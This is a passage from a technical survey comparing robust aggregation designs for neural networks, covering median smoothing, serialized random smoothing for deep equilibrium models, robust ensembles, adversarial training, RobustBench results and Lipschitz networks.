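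The proof reduces the problem to a vote. Let $t$ be the 84th percentile of the outputs on the clean image, and let each noisy copy vote yes if its output is at most $t$. On the clean image, 84% of the copies vote yes, and a perturbation of length $\sigma$ can lower that share to $\Phi(1-1)=50\%$ at worst. At least half of the outputs on the perturbed image are therefore at most $t$, and so is their median. The same argument from below shows that the median is at least the 16th percentile of the clean outputs.

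The output does not have to be bounded, and the interval is narrow whenever the noisy outputs agree. The guarantee is weaker than a certified label in one respect, because the median may move within the interval. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) uses both kinds of smoothing to bound forecasts of where people will walk. *FS-IQA* (2025) adds the noise to a network's internal features instead of the pixels and takes the median of the image-quality scores.

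Using more information about the function may give stronger certificates. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports larger average radii than a method that trims extreme outputs, although the test covered only three artificial functions with ten points each.

### A certified object detector

Chiang and colleagues applied median smoothing to the object detector YOLOv3 without retraining it. A detector returns a varying number of boxes in no fixed order, but taking a median requires matching boxes across the noisy copies. They therefore grouped the boxes by label and by position in a 3 × 3 grid, sorted each group by location, and filled any empty places with infinity. A denoising network cleaned each copy before the detector processed it.

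The method takes the median of each coordinate and computes its certified interval. A box counts as certified if its label cannot change and even the worst box within the intervals shares with the true box more than half of the area the two cover together. The test used 2,000 copies per image, with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\epsilon=0.36$, so the intervals run from about the 7.5th to the 92.5th percentile. If the detector misses an object in more than about 7.5% of the copies, the upper percentile is infinite and the box has no certificate.

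On 5,000 images from the COCO dataset, smoothing with the denoiser reduced YOLOv3's average precision, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the detections, from 48.7% to 31.9%. The certified average precision was 4.2%. Without the denoiser, the smoothed detector's average precision was 9.5% and its certified average precision was 0.4%. Two detectors that were more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing were less accurate than it afterward, with certified scores below 2%.

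An attack on the smoothed detector lowered recall, the share of objects found, by only 1.1 percentage points. Chiang and colleagues conclude that the certificate is probably quite loose. But the attack may have been weak, because it estimated each gradient from five noisy copies while the detector uses 2,000. Either way, 4.2% is far too low for practical use, and processing 2,000 copies multiplies the computation needed for detection by about 2,000.

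### Networks that iterate to a fixed point

The cost of smoothing is a particular problem for deep equilibrium models (DEQs). A DEQ applies one layer repeatedly until the result stops changing, so its output $\mathbf z^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbf z^*=f_\theta(\mathbf z^*,\mathbf x).$$

IRLS also ends at a fixed point, where another reweighting step returns the same estimate. RUNG and ProTransformer stop after a few steps, but a version of either that ran to convergence would be a DEQ. Liu suggests that the work on certifying DEQs could lead to certificates for the other models in his framework.

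The resemblance is only formal. The DEQs in the experiments below use ordinary learned layers without a robust penalty, and their guarantee comes entirely from the noise and the vote.

*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Serialized Random Smoothing* (Gao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to apply randomised smoothing to deep equilibrium models (DEQs). Earlier certificates for DEQs relied on tracking ranges of values through the network or limiting how fast its output could change. They required special kinds of DEQ and did not scale to ImageNet.

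The single layer has to be complex to make up for the lack of others, and the solver may apply it dozens of times. To certify an image, smoothing repeats the whole calculation for 10,000 noisy copies, so a 50-step solver applies the layer 500,000 times. In the experiments, certification took 12.9 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 88.3 seconds for an ImageNet image.

### Reusing the previous solution

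Because the noisy copies are similar, the solution for one should be close to the solution for the next. Serialized Random Smoothing (SRS) therefore starts the solver for each copy from the previous copy's solution, rather than from zero as a standard solver does, and runs only one or three steps. In practice, it processes the copies in batches and runs the solver in full on the first batch.

A layer that computes $0.8z+0.2x$ has its fixed point at $z=x$. Suppose the first copy has $x=1.00$ and the second has $x=1.05$. For the second copy, one step from zero gives 0.21, which is far from its fixed point of 1.05, while one step from the first copy's fixed point of 1.00 gives 1.01.

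But 1.01 is still closer to the first copy's solution than to the second's. If the boundary between two classes were at 1.03, the second copy's vote would go to the first copy's class instead of its own. The bound on $p_A$ assumes independent votes. If the solver made no progress, all 10,000 votes would repeat the first one and provide no more evidence than a single vote.

SRS corrects for this with a random check:

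1. It counts the votes $N_A$ for the winning class under the fast method.
2. It picks a random subset of the copies and classifies them again with the full solver, starting from zero.
3. From the disagreements, it calculates an upper bound $\overline{p_m}$ on the share of the winning votes that the full solver would not confirm.
4. It reduces the count to $N_A(1-\overline{p_m})$ and calculates the radius from the reduced count.

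Because the subset is random, the check works even if the fast votes depend strongly on one another. The two statistical bounds split the permitted error rate of 0.1% equally. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 copies vote for the winning class. A check of 1,000 copies includes 900 winning votes, and the full solver confirms 891 of them. The observed disagreement is 1%, but its upper bound is about 2.6%, which reduces the count of winning votes to about 8,760. With $\sigma=0.5$, the certified radius falls from about 0.61 to 0.55.

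### What the speed-up costs

The table gives certified accuracy at three radii, with $\sigma=0.5$ for CIFAR-10 and $\sigma=1$ for ImageNet.

| Network | Solver | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large | Standard, 30 steps | 67% | 45% | 23% | 12.89 |
| | Standard, 1 step | 28% | 13% | 5% | 1.06 |
| | SRS, 3 steps | 66% | 45% | 23% | 2.55 |
| | SRS, 1 step | 63% | 45% | 22% | 1.79 |
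| CIFAR-10, small | Standard, 30 steps | 62% | 38% | 22% | 3.08 |
| | SRS, 3 steps | 60% | 38% | 21% | 1.14 |
| | SRS, 1 step | 60% | 36% | 17% | 0.46 |
| ImageNet | Standard, 14 steps | 45% | 39% | 33% | 88.33 |
| | SRS, 3 steps | 44% | 39% | 33% | 27.48 |
| | SRS, 1 step | 40% | 34% | 32% | 15.21 |

The sevenfold speed-up requires a single step. It costs up to four percentage points of certified accuracy on the large CIFAR-10 network and up to five on the small one. Three steps cost at most two points but are only about three to five times as fast. (The paper's text attributes the sevenfold speed-up on the small network to three steps, which its own table contradicts.)

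The results for large radii don't fit the method as Gao and colleagues describe it. Their calculation of the largest possible radius uses 10,000 copies and rechecks 1,000 of them. Even if all 1,000 agree, $\overline{p_m}$ is 0.76%, so with $\sigma=0.5$ the radius can't exceed about 1.15. Yet they give the limit as 1.594 and report that one-step SRS certified 16% of images at a radius of 1.25 and 12% at 1.5. Certifying a radius of 1.5 would require rechecking more than 5,600 copies with the full solver, which alone would take over half the time of standard smoothing. Perhaps the code applies a different correction. The certified accuracies at smaller radii may also be somewhat too high, but the method's speed and the principle of the correction are not in doubt.

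Gao and colleagues also attacked the smoothed networks with a version of PGD that estimates gradients from up to 16 noisy copies. The attack never changed a prediction within its certified radius. This result is consistent with the statistical guarantee but can't confirm it.

Running a network to a fixed point adds little robustness by itself. With the same training and smoothing, the large DEQ had certified accuracies of 67%, 45% and 23% at the three radii, compared with 65%, 41% and 23% for ResNet-110, an ordinary network.

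Extending SRS to robust layers would take more work, since Gao and colleagues say that it does not apply directly to other architectures. A redescending penalty such as RUNG's can have several fixed points, so starting from the previous copy's solution could lead the solver to a different one than starting fresh would. The random check would detect the resulting disagreements, but the radius would be smaller. For ordinary classifiers, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces sampling by calculating the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network, and reports certification nearly ten times as fast.

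### An ensemble with a geometric median

Smoothing combines many answers from one network. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, also combine the answers of five networks for every noisy copy. Each member $i$ returns a vector $p_i$ of class probabilities, and one version of the method takes their geometric median,

$$\hat q=\arg\min_q\sum_{i=1}^5\lVert q-p_i\rVert ,$$

the probability vector with the smallest total distance to the five. Weiszfeld's algorithm, which is IRLS for this penalty, computes it. The other version takes a mean and weights each member by its certified accuracy on separate validation images.

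With two classes, the geometric median is the ordinary median of the probabilities for one class. If five members give the correct class probabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0 and 0, the mean of 0.36 picks the wrong class and the median of 0.6 picks the right one. If they give it 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.99 and 0.99, the mean of 0.67 is right and the median of 0.45 is wrong. The median therefore discounts a confident minority even when it is correct.

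CEAR trains its members on the softened predictions of teacher networks, with a different degree of softening for each member, so that their errors are less alike. It can also vary the training noise between members. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. SWEEN is an earlier smoothed ensemble that uses a weighted mean.

| Ensemble | Combination | $\sigma=0.25$, radius 0.5 | $\sigma=1$, radius 1 |
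|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 37% | 11% |
| SWEEN | Weighted mean | 46% | 16% |
| CEAR, equal training noise | Majority vote | 44% | 16% |
| | Weighted mean | 47% | 15% |
| | Geometric median | 51% | 16% |
| CEAR, varied training noise | Majority vote | 46% | 17% |
| | Weighted mean | 49% | 20% |
| | Geometric median | 45% | 18% |

The geometric median gives the best result at the smaller radius, but only with equal training noise. With varied noise, it is four points worse than the weighted mean. Sadig and colleagues conclude that the geometric median suits confident predictions and the weighted mean suits uncertain ones. This is plausible given the two-class example, but the differences are small and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs. At least one entry elsewhere must also be wrong, because certified accuracy can never rise with the radius,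 yet the single network's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet rises from 7% to 9% as the radius grows from 0.4 to 0.5.

It is also unclear whether the experiments used the geometric median. The paper says, when discussing computational requirements, that this version averages the logarithms of the probabilities. This average is not robust, because a single member with a probability close to zero can pull it down without limit.

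The certificate does not depend on which rule the code used to combine the ensemble's members. Sadig and colleagues treat the whole ensemble as the classifier $f$ and apply the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, which uses only the ensemble's vote shares under noise. The proof does not use the breakdown point of the geometric median. A better combining rule enlarges the certified radius only if it makes the ensemble give the same answer on more of the noisy copies.

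CEAR's resistance to actual attacks has been measured but not guaranteed. On CIFAR-10, attacks with a budget of 0.03 per pixel succeeded 96.6% of the time against the single network, 60.1% against SWEEN, 48.3% against CEAR with the geometric median and 46.0% against CEAR with the weighted mean. Within that budget, the change to an image can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.66, and no version of CEAR certified more than 15% of the images even at a radius of 1.5.

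The comparison also favours the ensembles. Sadig and colleagues attacked the single network directly, but attacked the ensembles one member at a time and tested how well the result transferred to the rest. They used three gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack and left out Square, which doesn't need gradients, even though CEAR adds noise at prediction time specifically to obscure them. An adaptive attacker would average the gradients over many noisy copies and target the combined output of all five members.

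## What the designs share, what they cost and how they compare with adversarial training

All the designs so far limit how much a single value can change a sum, an average or a vote. They differ in what the values are and in how many of them an attacker can reach. The table compares ten of these designs. A corrupted unit is the smallest thing that an attacker or an accident can replace.

| Design | What it combines | What replaces the mean | Corrupted unit | Retraining | Strongest test so far |
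|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMoM | Losses of training examples | Median of block averages | Example | From scratch | Simulated corruption |
| rRNet | Losses of training examples | Redescending M-estimator | Example | From scratch | Simulated corruption of 30% of examples |
| Soft Median | Descriptions of a node's neighbours | Average weighted by closeness to the median | Link | Yes | Adaptive attacks, with a small lead left |
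| RUNG | Descriptions of a node's neighbours | MCP estimate | Link | Yes | PGD on the defended network |
| RKDE | Kernel bumps around tokens | Huber or Hampel estimate | Token | Yes | Weak dense attacks, one of them gradient-free |
| ProTransformer | Values of tokens | MCP or Huber estimate | Token | No | Synonym attacks that query the defended network |
| Robustness Reprogramming | Terms of a neuron's sum | Median mixed with the sum | Term | Optional, but the best results need it | AutoAttack |
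| PatchGuard | Class evidence from image regions | Sum without the strongest window | Region | Yes | Proof for every patch up to a stated size |
| Derandomised smoothing | Votes from image strips | Majority vote | Vote | Yes | Proof for every patch up to a stated size |
| Median smoothing | Outputs for noisy copies | Median | Output for one copy | No | Proof for dense perturbations, at a stated confidence |

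### Where the guarantee matches the threat

A breakdown point helps only if the corrupted units stay in the minority. The construction of the last three designs keeps them there. Small receptive fields limit how many features a patch can reach, narrow strips limit how many votes it can change, and noise limits how far a perturbation can shift the distribution of the outputs. These designs also aggregate at the end of the network, so no later layer can spread the remaining damage, which is why their proofs cover the final prediction.

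The training losses also match their threat fairly well when the threat is mislabelled or poisoned data, where the corrupted share is usually unknown but often small. Their connection to evasion is only an analogy, because evasion attacks happen after training, when the loss is no longer used.

False links in a graph are contamination in the sense used in robust statistics, but they can outnumber the true links at a node with few neighbours. In attention, the attacker can influence the attention mass that determines the majority. The assumptions of robust statistics fit least well inside a neuron, because its terms are not repeated measurements of one quantity and the usual image attacks change all of them. The case for robust neurons therefore depends on experiments, where the main competitor is adversarial training.

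### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training keeps the architecture and changes the training problem to

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i),$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any input value. For each batch of images, an attack such as PGD searches for the perturbation $\delta$ with the highest loss, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images.

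In a linear classifier with label $y$ equal to 1 or −1 and score $w\cdot x$, the margin is $y\,w\cdot x$. The worst perturbation moves every input by $\varepsilon$ against the label, which lowers the margin by exactly $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$. Adversarial training uses this reduced margin, so it favours weights with a small $\lVert w\rVert_1$. This norm determines how far a dense attack can move a neuron's sum, and replacing the sum with a median doesn't reduce it.

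No attack on a deep network is sure to find the worst perturbation. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the true worst-case loss and gives no guarantee, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates accuracy from stability. A network fails under attack either because it misclassifies the clean image or because the clean image is classified correctly but lies too close to a decision boundary. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term:

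$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\lambda\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_i)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(x_i+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p_\theta(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The second term penalises any change in the prediction, whether or not the prediction was correct, so it doesn't need a label. A larger $\lambda$ makes predictions more stable but reduces clean accuracy.

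### The current standings

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that researchers later find. The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results at a perturbation size of 8/255. The parameter counts are calculated from the networks' dimensions.

| Training | Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
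| Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 37 million | None | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| With improved augmentation, 2022 | ResNet-18 | 11 million | None | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| With generated data, 2021 | PreActResNet-18 | 11 million | 100 million | 87.35% | 58.50% |
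| Leader, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Much of the progress since 2019 came from larger networks and more data. The leader's synthetic set is 6,000 times as large as CIFAR-10's own training set of 50,000 images. The leader may no longer be the strongest existing network, since Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

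The robust-neuron ResNet18 scores 52.60% under AutoAttack, about the same as the ResNet-18 in the table, which has five points more clean accuracy. This comparison assumes that the robust-neuron model was tested at the usual 8/255, which the paper doesn't state. ProTransformer reached 33.4% without adversarial training, but that is well below the 2018 result, and the attack was weaker than AutoAttack.

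On ImageNet, the leaderboard uses a perturbation size of 4/255. The top network in Bunzel's tables is a Swin-L, a large transformer, with 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The best small ViT with robust kernel attention had 44.5% accuracy under PGD at 1/255. The networks differ greatly in size, so we can't infer much about the layer's value from these results, but they show how far the published tests are from the standard ones.

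Two leaderboard entries also show that adding a robust component to a trained network can improve its results under AutoAttack but make them worse than the base network's under attacks that take the component into account. One is MeanSparse, the add-on in that Swin-L, which suppresses small variations of features around their mean. The other adds a block whose state evolves towards a stable equilibrium, much as in a deep equilibrium model. In the table, the first two rows and the last refer to CIFAR-10, and the third refers to the separate RobustBench standings for CIFAR-100.

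| Add-on and base network | Base | Add-on, AutoAttack | Add-on, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable equilibrium block, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

The stronger attack on MeanSparse used a smooth substitute for the add-on when computing gradients, and the one on the equilibrium block included adversarial images prepared on the base network. The image experiments with robust neurons and ProTransformer left out both checks. A lead of a few points under AutoAttack alone is therefore weak evidence that an unusual layer improves robustness.

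RobustBench normally excludes networks that use randomness or an optimisation loop to make a prediction, because these features can defeat particular attacks without making the network much more robust. The exclusion for randomness covers randomised smoothing. Unrolled IRLS is a borderline case of an optimisation loop, which may partly explain why robust layers rarely appear in the standings.

RobustBench doesn't list training compute, but the main part is easy to estimate. Each attack step needs about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training against a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much per image. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) calls this an obstacle to larger models. Some alternatives need less computation. Gradient-norm training, for example, uses clean images and penalises the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input.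 *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodriguez-Munoz) reports that this method reaches 52% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 56% for leading adversarial training, and uses 60% of the computation.

The two approaches are also compatible. In the experiments on graphs and text, robust layers with adversarial training did better than either alone.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

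A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if a change of length $d$ in the input never changes the output by more than $Ld$. This limits the effect of dense perturbations directly. Brau and colleagues derive a certificate from it. If $F_y$ is the highest class score and $F_j$ the second highest, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{F_y(x)-F_j(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the prediction. For $L=1$ and scores of 3 and 2, the radius is about 0.71. The calculation needs one run of the network, whereas randomised smoothing needs thousands of noisy copies, and the result holds with certainty. Like any certificate of stability, it also protects wrong predictions.

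Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on $L$, but the bound is often very loose. Ten layers that can each double a change have a combined bound of 1,024, even if no change grows nearly that much. Designers therefore use layers that preserve lengths, which keep the bound at 1 without wasting capacity. *LipNeXt* learns orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, and replaces convolutions with shifts of features between neighbouring positions. It also proves that a convolution on a single channel preserves lengths only if it shifts the image, possibly with a change of sign. The design leaves out attention because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

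Robust estimators do poorly when judged by their Lipschitz constants, for the same reason as in Lai and Bayraktar's analysis of the median. For the 576 terms of a typical convolution, the median's constant is 24 times the mean's. A redescending estimate has no finite constant if it can jump from one cluster of values to another, as some do.

For a long time, Lipschitz networks were small and had poor accuracy on ImageNet. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion parameters, and reports up to 8% higher certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 than earlier Lipschitz networks. RobustBench allows much larger perturbations. It permits a change of up to 4/255 in each of the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image, which can add up to a Euclidean length of 6.1.

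*LiST* (2026) explains that certified accuracy is a lower bound on a network's true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. The two can be close. One older CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 32.24% provable accuracy at 8/255 and 32.64% accuracy under attack, but only 44.73% on clean images. It was certified by tracking ranges of values rather than by its Lipschitz constant. The leader's 73.71% has no certified lower bound.

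### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the trade-off can be unavoidable. In their example, the label $y$ is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time, and each of 100 weak features is $0.3y$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features reduces the noise's standard deviation to 0.1, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

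An attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 shifts the average from 0.3 to −0.3, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. A change of 0.6 can't turn the strong feature from 1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature has an accuracy of 95% with or without the attack.

No classifier can do well on both clean and attacked examples. The attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so an attacked example with a correct strong feature is indistinguishable from a clean example of the other class with a wrong one. A classifier therefore cannot label both correctly. If its clean accuracy is 99%, its accuracy under attack is at most $\frac{0.95}{0.05}\times1\%=19\%$.

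Robust statistics doesn't help against this attack, which moves the median of the weak features by the same 0.6 as their mean. Using the median would also reduce this network's clean accuracy from 99.87% to about 99.2%, because the median is a less efficient estimator.

The example depends on an attack strong enough to make one class look like the other. People still recognise an object after a small image perturbation, so an accurate and robust image classifier should be possible in principle. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang and colleagues (2022) also dispute the usual definition of robustness. The usual objective trains a network to give the same prediction everywhere near a training image. They argue that this makes the network too smooth, because the correct class probabilities may change slightly between nearby images and the network should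 follow those changes.

In practice, adversarially trained networks are still less accurate on clean data than ordinary ones, though more data and larger networks have narrowed the gap. Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where figures existed for exactly the same architecture, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is only about one point below the ordinary WideResNet listed there, but it has ten times as many parameters. On CIFAR-100, the leading network's clean accuracy of 75.22% is still five and a half points below that of an ordinary WideResNet-28-10.

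Some robust layers avoid most of this loss of clean accuracy. RUNG had almost the same clean accuracy as a GCN on citation graphs, while convolutional networks with a fixed share of the median lost much more accuracy.

### Paying at training or at prediction

Adversarial training adds computation only during training, while a robust layer slows every prediction. Suppose a network trains on 50,000 images for 100 passes, with a ten-step attack on each image in every pass. If each attack step takes as much computation as three predictions, the attack adds the equivalent of 150 million predictions. A robust layer that takes 2.3 times as long, as ProTransformer did with three steps, adds the same amount of computation after about 115 million predictions. A popular service might reach that number quickly, but a medical classifier might never reach it.

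Thresholds also have a less visible drawback, because a threshold of 4 is meaningful only relative to the typical distance between values. If training doubles all the values in a layer, the same threshold becomes half as large relative to the distances between them. Classical statistical methods rescale residuals by a robust measure of spread such as the median absolute deviation, as rRNet does for its errors. RUNG and ProTransformer use fixed thresholds, which someone has to choose for each dataset and model. Wang and colleagues distinguish a robust system, which tolerates uncertainty with a fixed setting, from an adaptive one, which changes its setting as it learns more about current conditions. Rescaling the threshold would make a design somewhat adaptive, but an attacker could then try to influence the scale.

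Other defences have settings too. Adversarial training needs a perturbation size, and a network trained for 8/255 has no particular protection against a patch. Lipschitz networks have the most transparent setting. *LiST* shows that dividing the class scores by a temperature during training is equivalent to changing the network's Lipschitz constant. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the temperature to set the balance between accuracy and stability.

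### Outliers that carry information

A robust estimator can't distinguish a corrupted value from a rare one that matters. In training, a redescending loss may therefore ignore unusual examples that are correctly labelled. Inside a network, the massive activations of trained transformers are the clearest example of rare values that matter.

In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) set the largest activations to zero in three trained models and compared this with removing the same number of activations at random. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether or not they are right.

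| Model | Activations removed | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

Their explanation is geometric. A ReLU neuron changes its behaviour where its weighted sum $w\cdot x+b$ crosses zero, and the distance from $x$ to that boundary is $\lvert w\cdot x+b\rvert/\lVert w\rVert$. One very large entry in $x$ makes the sum large for most neurons, so a small perturbation rarely pushes it across zero, and the network is more stable. The experiment didn't test a robust layer, and it doesn't fully isolate this effect, because removing the activations also damages accuracy, and a damaged network may be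 unstable for other reasons.

Massive activations also affect attention. According to earlier work that Fahradyan and colleagues cite, they can draw nearly all of the attention mass to one token, often the first in the text, which carries little meaning. Ordinary attention still adds small contributions from the other tokens, but a robust layer with the ℓ1 penalty would discard them because one token holds most of the mass. This may be one way massive activations contribute to the loss of clean accuracy in larger models, and measuring the attention mass of the discarded tokens would test it.

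Fahradyan and colleagues also cite a finding that replacing massive activations with their average over many inputs hardly affects performance. These activations seem to act as fixed offsets, so a possible remedy is for a robust layer to subtract the usual offset before identifying unusual values.

### Natural corruption

Most deployed networks receive images degraded by bad weather or cheap cameras more often than images altered by an attacker. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) defines natural robustness as a model's ability to keep its performance under image corruptions that arise naturally, such as noise in low light. ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for this, applies 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity.

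Random noise is much less harmful than an attack of the same size. If a neuron has 576 inputs with equal weights $a$, and each input changes by $\varepsilon$, an attacker can align the signs and move the sum by $576\,a\varepsilon$. With random signs, the typical shift is only $\sqrt{576}\,a\varepsilon=24\,a\varepsilon$. Brau and colleagues accordingly note that adversarial perturbations rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

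Robust statistics addresses only some of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, is contamination, and median filters are a classic remedy for it. The mean is the better choice for Gaussian noise because it is more efficient than the median. Fog, blur and changes of contrast alter all the pixels in a coordinated way, so no estimator of a centre can remove them by discounting a minority of pixels.

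Gains against attacks need not carry over to noise or natural shifts in the data. *RobustBench* ranks models separately on common corruptions. There is little evidence that robust layers help with either. Robust kernel attention improved accuracy on difficult natural photographs, but a transformer without it did better still, and the learned aggregation rules helped only slightly against Gaussian noise. According to Fahradyan and colleagues, work by Crabbé and colleagues (2024) links large activations to robustness under natural shifts in ImageNet, so a layer that suppresses every outlier might weaken that kind of robustness.

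### Large models and deployed systems

Among the studies described above, the largest test of a robust attention layer used the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA. Massive activations are well known in large models, but the direct evidence on them here comes from much smaller ones. Neither result shows how a robust layer would affect a current frontier model, which processes far longer inputs and goes through several more stages of training.

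Long inputs also increase the computation. Each robust step computes the distance from every output to every value, so there are as many distances as attention scores. For an input of 100,000 tokens without masking, that is ten billion distances per attention head and step. Modern attention software saves memory by never storing the full table of scores, so a robust version would need similarly specialised code to be practical.

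The papers on the designs in the table report experiments on benchmarks and simulations, not use in a product. This is weak evidence that the designs are not deployed, since companies seldom publish such details of their systems. Gradient clipping is the part of robust statistics most clearly used in large-scale practice. Wang and colleagues list it among the robust training techniques that underlie modern GPT models. It adds almost no computation and does not slow the trained network's predictions.
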